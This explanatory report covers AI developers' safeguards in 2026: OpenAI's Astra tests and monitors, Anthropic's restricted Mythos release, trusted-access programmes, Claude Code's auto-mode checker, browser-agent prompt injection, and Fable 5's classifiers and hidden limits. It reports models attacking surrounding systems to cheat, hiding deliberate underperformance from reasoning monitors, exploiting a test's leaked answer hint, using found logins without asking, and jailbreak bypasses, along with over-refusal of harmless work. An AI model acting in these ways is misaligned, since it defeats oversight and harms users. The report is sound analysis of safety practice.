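To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, strengthened its safeguard classifiers, and applied stricter limits to accounts that looked risky. Without its other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies also attacked Astra with those safeguards in place, and none found a trick serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

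To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI relied on alignment training and a monitor like the one it uses internally. It also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models very hard or impossible tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can happen before the monitor steps in, because the monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action first.

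OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also weakens the case for relying on monitors. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over what its written reasoning reveals. Researchers told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. A capability threshold offers little protection against such a model, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra underperforms on purpose without instructions.

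### What customers got

OpenAI described Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, and by 29 September the model was also running Dots. But OpenAI at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Ordinary customers got Astra's general abilities but very little help with attacking computers. With the standard safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that shows a flaw is dangerous. For organisations and individuals approved for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme, it completed 92 per cent. Their access also raised completion of simulated attacks for testing defences from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. Even with this access, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests, because the programme is meant for defensive work.

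The safeguards also interrupted people who weren't trying to hack anything. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or Codex could sometimes review what the agent had done and let it continue, but tasks sent through the API would stop.

Biology users faced a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent.

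### Why ratings and retention cannot set a threshold

The measures developers use to improve products are of little help in deciding when a capability is too dangerous. Someone who gets a working exploit from a chatbot will probably be satisfied with the response, and the owner of the computer they attack has no way to rate it.

Usage data also comes from a model with its safeguards on. If no customer has carried out a serious attack, the model may be incapable of one or the safeguards may have stopped it. The developer needs to know which, so OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse. Some of the danger also arises before a model has any customers, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

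These harms are also extremely rare. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $200 billion of damage (both figures are invented). The expected loss is $200 million a year, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance of no such attack in the first year, and the developer's records for that year would then look the same as if the model were harmless. The *Preparedness Framework* notes in a footnote that past use is an important source of information about existing risks, but that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

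Usage data becomes more helpful once a developer has chosen safeguards. It can show which harmless requests the safeguards block and how people try to get around them.

### Are the thresholds firm enough?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomes its clearer structure and its attention to models misbehaving inside the company. But it argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't say how confident OpenAI must be that they work. It also raises concerns about where the thresholds are set, especially the cyber ones. The Astra release supports the first objection, because OpenAI published many test results but didn't say what figure would have meant the safeguards were insufficient. Its leadership also relied partly on an internal report that the company kept private to avoid helping attackers.

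OpenAI defends flexible thresholds by arguing that tests are only approximations, so people must weigh all the evidence. Astra's biology results support this, since anyone going strictly by the raw scores would have mistaken its refusals for ignorance. But the same flexibility could let a company explain away a bad result. OpenAI also chooses the warning scores. It set those for new tests of Critical biological ability using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admitted that this was difficult. In one of these tests, which involves predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a provisional warning score of 0.60, which a different group of experts might have set higher or lower.

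Another complaint is that companies change their rules just as models approach the limits. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but it did not do so in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from early October to 9 November do not include a new version, and none appears to have come out by early December.

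OpenAI replies that the old rules covered too little. It wants the new framework to combine safeguards for training and release, and to account for the settings where models work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be stricter than the 2025 framework, which requires safeguards during development mainly for models at or near a threshold. But OpenAI presents full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards.

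Changing the tests is easier to justify. OpenAI retired its earlier cyber tests because its models had become too good at them. It dropped a biology test partly because some early versions of a model had worked out a hidden fact about the answers from a carelessly named software setting. Keeping such tests would make results easier to compare over time, but the tests would no longer measure the danger well.

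The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions guard against developers repeatedly lowering their standards to match each other, but the least careful developer can still influence how much protection OpenAI requires.

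## What forms do safety limits take in a product?

A safety framework can require safeguards but leave open what customers will notice. A developer can choose who gets a model, check people's identities before unlocking certain abilities, leave material out of the model's training, or restrict what the model does as an agent. The developer can also add classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, or give teenagers a separate version. These limits stop different kinds of harm and affect whose complaints the developer hears.

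### Releasing a model to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company was concerned that the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. It gave the model to companies and non-profits that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the arrangement.

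The aim was to give defenders a head start in finding flaws, since attackers can use a flaw until the software's maker fixes it and people install the fix. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

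Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

Flaws still have to be patched once they are found. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them. A long list of known flaws may add to the danger if it leaks before the fixes are ready.

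*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* likens the launch to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its text model GPT-2 while publicising the model's dangers. Warnings like these are also good advertising. But outsiders can check some of Anthropic's evidence. The makers of the affected software have patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many of the others, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the details. Once Anthropic reveals those details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

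A restricted release also gives the developer power over other companies. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The model was also the best at coding that Anthropic had tested, so a partner's engineers had reason to want it for more than security. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large security projects of this kind.

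The partners could give Anthropic expert feedback, because a browser's own engineers can tell whether a reported flaw is real. But they could say little about how a student or an accountant would use the model, or how often a safeguard would interrupt such people by mistake. Anthropic planned to learn that by testing new cyber safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model that it would release widely.

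### Checking who is asking

Trusted access programmes reach more people than a restricted release does. Everyone can use the model, but only verified users get certain abilities. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced, authorised attacks on systems that the customer wants to test. OpenAI accepts individuals only for Blue, with rare exceptions. An individual applicant goes through these steps:

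1. The applicant needs a paid plan, must be at least 18 and must live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme.
2. They turn on stricter account security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves the person signing in is the account's owner. A passkey saved on a phone is not enough.
3. They complete an identity check, which includes government ID and the kind of customer check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
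4. OpenAI reviews the request, considering the person's identity, the risks, the intended work and what the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely.
5. After approval, the user switches Daybreak on when a task needs it. Otherwise the ordinary safeguards apply.

Unlike the identity check, the security key protects against account theft. Approved accounts are worth stealing, but a thief who has only the password cannot sign in.

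Organisations apply for Daybreak through a separate process and describe their security work. A large contract does not guarantee approval. An approved organisation's administrators choose which employees or projects get access. The organisation may use Daybreak only on systems it owns or has permission to test, and cannot build it into products for its own customers.

The benefits vary by model. OpenAI tested Astra with Blue access for its September system card, but by December its help pages said that Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users unless their organisation also has Red approval. Without Red approval, Blue users have to switch to GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna to get fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to give Blue users the looser safeguards on Astra too. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red.

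The rules exclude minors, people in unsupported regions and anyone who cannot pay or obtain a suitable key, and mistakes exclude others. OpenAI admitted that a fault in its verification process had led it to remove Blue access from some individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of success. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check but still being refused, although Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted them instantly. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so someone who is wrongly refused has little information about why.

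Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October 2026. Individuals, such as independent researchers and people who find bugs for rewards, can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owners' permission, and Anthropic limits it to 75 users in each organisation. Specialized Access, limited to 25, is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Project Glasswing's members are moving to this level.

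Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access favour established firms. A testing company can submit an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic also keeps data from nearly everyone in the programme to monitor for misuse, which may deter customers with confidential work.

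Price can also keep people from using a model they are allowed to use. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they may not be able to afford an expensive model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help these volunteers secure their software.

These methods work less well for biology. A security tester can show that a bank has authorised an attack on its own computers, but no equivalent document distinguishes most legitimate biology from harmful work. Scientists who make live vaccines, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.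 A scientist in one of those programmes may have a real doctorate and employer, so checking credentials may not exclude them.

In August 2026 Anthropic still blocked Fable 5 from helping with virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use the model for their research. To address this, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives qualifying life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. OpenAI says applicants to its equivalent program must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. An amateur or a biologist between jobs cannot meet those conditions, even for a harmless project.

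As with age prediction, a stricter identity check stops more attackers but also turns away more legitimate users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect verification to prevent all misuse, so some safeguards stay on after approval.

Verified users can tell a developer which blocked tasks were real work, because the developer knows something about their jobs. But these users were willing to do the paperwork, so a company that studied only them would not learn how many qualified people looked at the requirements and gave up.

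### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Identity checks and classifiers work only while the developer runs the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model and run it themselves. These users can leave out the checks and classifiers and retrain the model to refuse less. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has a stronger reason to limit what the model learns before release.

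Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. Moonshot said this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported. The model still scored much higher than its predecessor, which got 33 per cent.

Hacking ability is probably hard to remove from a model because it depends heavily on general skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, and a developer cannot remove those skills without ruining the product. Removal should work better when the danger comes from specific facts that a capable model could not easily work out. Even then, a user can supply the missing facts in a prompt or train the model on them.

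Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Until then it could have withdrawn the model, added a classifier or restricted the service to verified customers. Now these measures would affect only people who use Moonshot's own service, because the company cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

Removing training material also has the drawback that users may not notice it. Someone who gets a refusal knows that a safeguard stopped them and can complain, but a security teacher who asks a model about something missing from its training may get a poor answer and conclude that the model isn't very good. If the teacher runs the model privately, Moonshot won't see the conversation, just as it wouldn't see an attacker's.

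### Asking permission and automating the answer

An agent can do harm without a malicious user. A coding agent that misunderstands a request may delete files, publish a password or change a live website. Early versions of Claude Code therefore asked for permission before editing a file or running most commands, so the user could see each proposed action and stop it.

Asking the user to approve each action works well for ten actions. If an agent asks 200 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, the user spends more than half an hour a day on requests that are almost all harmless. People begin to approve them without reading them. Some turn the requests off instead, which leaves them less protected than if the system had asked less often.

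Anthropic reported in a March 2026 engineering post that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. A user who read every request would also approve most of them if most were harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users were careless. To measure carelessness, a developer would need to know what share of harmful requests users approve.

Developers can reduce how often an agent asks for permission by putting it in a sandbox, an environment where it can reach only certain files and websites. The user sets the boundaries once, and the agent asks only when a task requires crossing them. Anthropic said in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use.

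Auto mode passes many of the remaining requests to a second model, which first judges quickly whether an action looks risky. If the action looks risky, the second model reasons about it more carefully before allowing or blocking it. This model receives the user's request and the action Claude is attempting, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot use them to persuade it to approve the action.

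Anthropic published error rates for both steps:

| | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Real cases of Claude overstepping that the check missed | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Invented attempts to leak data that the check missed | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The second step makes the product far less irritating but lets through more harmful actions. The check missed about nine of 52 cases, or 17 per cent, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases were deliberately hard, and in each one Claude went beyond what the user wanted, for example by using a login it had found without asking first.

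If a checker has a 0.4 per cent error rate and its errors are independent, there is about a 55 per cent chance that it will wrongly block at least one action during a task with 200 actions that need checking. After a block, Claude Code therefore lets Claude continue and prompts it to find a safer way. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on how they handled permission requests before. It is a clear improvement for someone who had turned them off, but may be worse for someone who read each one carefully. Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. But habits change quickly, and four months after the release, Thariq Shihipar told Willison that he could hardly remember pressing "yes" and "allow".

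Automating the check also changes what the developer can learn. Each time a user refused a request, they showed Anthropic an action they did not want. With auto mode, Anthropic's model makes most of the decisions. If it allows an action the user did not want, the company finds out only if a user notices the damage and reports it or staff find it in a review.

### Opening a browser agent in stages

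Browser agents face an additional problem because strangers write most of what they read. Someone may put instructions for the agent in a web page or email, an attack called prompt injection. An agent that follows them could send the user's private messages to a stranger.

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, which can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser, as a research preview for 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan. Before the release, it tried 123 test attacks, covering 29 scenarios, on a version that acted without asking the user. Safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6 per cent to 11.2 per cent. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

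Users chose which websites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some types of site entirely, including financial services, and added classifiers to look for suspicious instructions. These safeguards made the tool less useful, since shopping and paying bills are among the chores people most want to hand over.

An attack that works one time in nine is a serious risk to users, and Anthropic said it wanted the rate much closer to zero before a wider release. In November 2025 it opened the tool to all Max subscribers and reported that attacks on a version using Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, which it still called a meaningful risk. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the November test used an attacker that adapted its attempts, which probably made it the harder test. All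 paying subscribers got access in December.

Like a small A/B test, a preview with 1,000 people can easily miss rare events such as real attacks. A month without trouble is therefore almost no evidence that the agent can resist them, which is what the attack tests measured. The preview is much better at showing which chores people try, where the agent gets stuck and which permission requests annoy users.

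Even those lessons came from people who paid at least $100 a month for Claude and volunteered to try an unfinished tool. They were probably more patient than most people and better at spotting an agent's mistakes. The narrower a release is, the less the developer can learn from it about ordinary users, and the developer knows least about them when it decides whether to give them access.

| Limit | Mainly prevents | Cost to users | What the developer can learn |
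|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | Attackers getting the model before defenders have fixed flaws | Nearly everyone goes without | Expert judgments from a few organisations |
| Trusted access | Anonymous misuse of dangerous abilities | Identity checks, delays and wrongful refusals | Which blocked tasks verified professionals need |
| Removal from training | Easy misuse of specific knowledge, even in downloaded copies | Gaps that look like ordinary mistakes | Little or nothing from private copies |
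| Classifiers with fallback | Risky requests from the general public | Weaker answers, sometimes to harmless questions | Which requests the classifier flags, and complaints from many kinds of user |
| Permission requests | Actions that an attentive user would refuse | Interruptions and fatigue | Which actions users refuse |
| Auto mode | Many, but not all, harmful actions by an agent | Some harmless actions blocked | The checker's decisions, but few direct judgments from users |
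| Staged preview | Early faults reaching everyone | A wait, and an unfinished tool for those admitted | How volunteers use it, but little about rare attacks |

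## How did safeguards and complaints reshape Claude Fable 5?

On 9 June 2026, two months after deciding not to make Mythos Preview generally available, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. It came in two versions with the same weights. Project Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which passed requests on certain subjects to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

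In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three such subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). The biology rule was the broadest. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed on almost everything to do with biology. Anthropic was worried that models could now do real scientific work and that well-funded groups might use Fable 5 for dangerous research. In one test, its new models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not trained them for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models.

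Anthropic later estimated that narrowing the biology rule before launch would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. It launched with the broader rule, so programmers and accountants got the model in June, while biologists and medical students had to wait for most of what they wanted. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, acknowledged on launch day that the company would block some harmless requests at first (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

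### The classifier and its safety margin

Anthropic trains Fable 5's biology classifier on examples based on a set of written rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution. The rules describe what the classifier should block and what it should allow. For example, a rule might allow questions about a blood test but block requests to redesign a virus. After training, Anthropic checks that the classifier still catches harmful requests.

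In Anthropic's own apps, a request goes through these steps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*:

1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories.
2. If they flag nothing, Fable answers. They can still stop an answer partway through.
3. If they flag something, an Opus model answers the same request, and a notice tells the user about the switch.
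4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The flagged text is still in the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again.

Companies that use Fable through the API get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic also has to decide how risky a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Many requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. For example, both a defender and an attacker might want to find the flaws in a program. The classifier blocks harmful and ambiguous requests, plus some that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Someone who disguises a request to look slightly safer than it is will probably only get answers to requests in the margin. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

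The safeguards did well in tests before the launch. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. Another outside tester sent harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short trial, and Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

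### Why most flags are mistakes

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones, the same problem as in detecting ChatGPT users in crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest makes 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in 106 is right.

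A wider safety margin catches more harmful requests but makes this ratio worse. The second row below shows the result if the wider margin catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and flags 3 per cent of harmless ones.

| Illustrative setting | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 95 | 9,999 |
| Wider margin | 99 | 29,997 |

The wider margin catches four more harmful requests and flags 19,998 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each extra catch. That tradeoff could be reasonable if one of the four might lead to an epidemic, but not if the worst outcome is a spam email. Fallback makes mistaken flags less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from a good model, but it doesn't reduce how many there are.

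The day after Claude Fable 5 launched, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that it was refusing customers' harmless questions. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, lists complaints involving sheep RNA data, a CV and shopping lists. One user said the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguard.

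These complaints involve two different problems. The sheep data was biology, and Anthropic had chosen to send nearly all biology to Opus, so the classifier worked as intended. A shopping list isn't biology or hacking, so flagging one was an error even by Anthropic's rules, unless something else in the conversation triggered the classifier. Better training could fix the second problem, but Anthropic had to change its rules to fix the first. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

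### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also had a fourth safeguard, which Anthropic did not mention in the launch announcement. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train very large models or designing chips for them. Anthropic wrote in the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would be less effective on these requests and that users would not be told. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. Anthropic planned to limit the model by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or adding a small set of retrained weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

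Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. The company's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the least likely to comply. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the company is still uncertain how severe the risk is.

Critics quoted by Goldman objected to both the limits and the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly published models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic could still use its own best model for AI research while holding others back. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading lab instead give up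 using its top model for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with its views. The hidden limits were worse because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. That doubt could affect far more people than those behind the 0.03 per cent of traffic Anthropic meant to limit.

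*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, explains that secrecy would also have hurt Anthropic. Users had helped improve earlier classifiers by reporting blocks on harmless requests. They could not have reported blocks they could not see, so Anthropic would have had less information about its errors and less pressure to fix them. The researcher's friends in AI safety could not tell whether their work would trigger the limits and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

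Anthropic gave in on 10 June, one day after the launch. It apologised and told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now send requests that triggered the fourth safeguard to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did with requests about biology and cybersecurity, and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

In the same statement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that visible safeguards would flag more harmless work while it improved the classifiers. An attacker who sees a notice knows that an attempt has failed and can reword it until something gets through. The essay on silent safeguards mentions a published method that automates this search. A hidden limit is much harder to detect, because a slightly worse answer could have many causes. Anthropic said that this had let it aim the hidden limits narrowly. Visible ones would need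 a wider margin to withstand repeated attempts.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not settle the essay's question of why Anthropic did not also hide the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which guard against dangers that seem more serious. One possible reason is that those classifiers flagged so much harmless work that secretly weakening the answers would have misled far more people.

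Because of the protest, users got a notice and a proper answer from another model, but probably also more interruptions. One commenter on the essay had already been switched from Fable to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answers were good enough that the commenter knew about the switch only from the notice. But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wrote that dropping the whole category would have been much better.

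### How often did Fable 5 fall back?

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Developments Today gives the company's figure as about 0.05 per cent of queries. Both could be true, because a session can contain many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05 per cent chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger at least once in about 5 per cent of 100-query sessions, and a coding agent can easily make 100 queries in a session.

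The lower figure may also describe only the AI-development limits. It is close to Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent for that safeguard alone, and Developments Today took it from another article. The figure for sessions comes directly from Anthropic and is safer to use.

Outside evaluators recorded much higher rates because they asked harder questions on different subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects results from several of them, including the testing companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI and the team behind Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on long tasks.

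| Who measured it | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered | Under 5 per cent |
| Anthropic, relayed by Developments Today | Queries that fell back | About 0.05 per cent |
| Anthropic | Traffic expected to trigger the hidden AI-development limits | About 0.03 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a set of ten tests that fell back | About 8 per cent |
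| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks that Fable 5 refused | About 35 per cent |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions that Fable 5 refused | Nearly 100 per cent |

None of these figures is a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifiers flagged. To calculate that, someone would have to decide which requests were harmless. Test questions are mostly harmless, so the evaluators' rates come closer to it for their own subjects, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic's average doesn't show how fallbacks were spread across customers. If 4 per cent of sessions fell back, most customers might never see a notice while a biology teacher saw one every day.

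A count of flagged queries can also understate how many queries Opus answers in place of Fable. If only the twentieth query in a 100-query session is flagged, Opus answers it and the remaining 80 unless the user switches back.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 with and without the fallback to Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second when Opus could answer the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56 per cent and the rank to 94th. Opus had therefore supplied correct answers to more than a third of the questions. The switch hardly mattered to people who just wanted answers, but the product was much less useful for this kind of science to companies using the API without a fallback.

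Switching to Opus may reduce performance more on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus took over. The tasks Opus took over may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the switch lowered the score.

Another safeguard limited what outsiders could measure. Anthropic required customers to let it keep all their Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, including businesses with stricter arrangements for other models. It said it would use the data only for safety, including finding false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, did not run its verified test because it refused to let Anthropic keep its secret questions. The Batch concluded that evaluators should report how much of a model's ability customers receive, as well as its best score.

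### Suspension and return

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

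The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could produce the same results. Bove reports that the Trump administration feared hostile groups could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models. Many users, by contrast, had complained that the classifiers blocked too much.

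Anthropic trained a new classifier while it negotiated. The government let it restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

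This problem affected some of Fable 5's most important customers. it-daily's *False Positives* describes reports from developers that Fable 5 would not check source code for unused lines without switching to Opus. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most, and words such as "security", "hook" and "unsafe" could trigger the safeguard. In Rust, "unsafe" is a keyword that marks code whose memory safety the compiler cannot fully check, and it is hard to avoid in some kinds of work.

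It is hard to tell how much safety the stricter classifier added. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the main benefits may have been closing one known gap and ending the suspension. Anthropic had a commercial reason to accept more false positives, since it could earn more from a model that interrupted programmers than from one that was suspended.

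The suspension also cut short subscribers' access to Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to include the model in subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, but subscribers had it for about three days. When it returned, they could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits to keep using it.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use, and was easy to find. Anthropic also invited security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. Confirmed reports give Anthropic a reason to widen the same safety margin that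 users' complaints about false positives give it a reason to narrow.

### The August biology update

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. The company described harmless uses in much more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products.

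The new rules let Fable 5 explain lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. They still blocked most professional biology research, but Anthropic was planning trusted access for that work.

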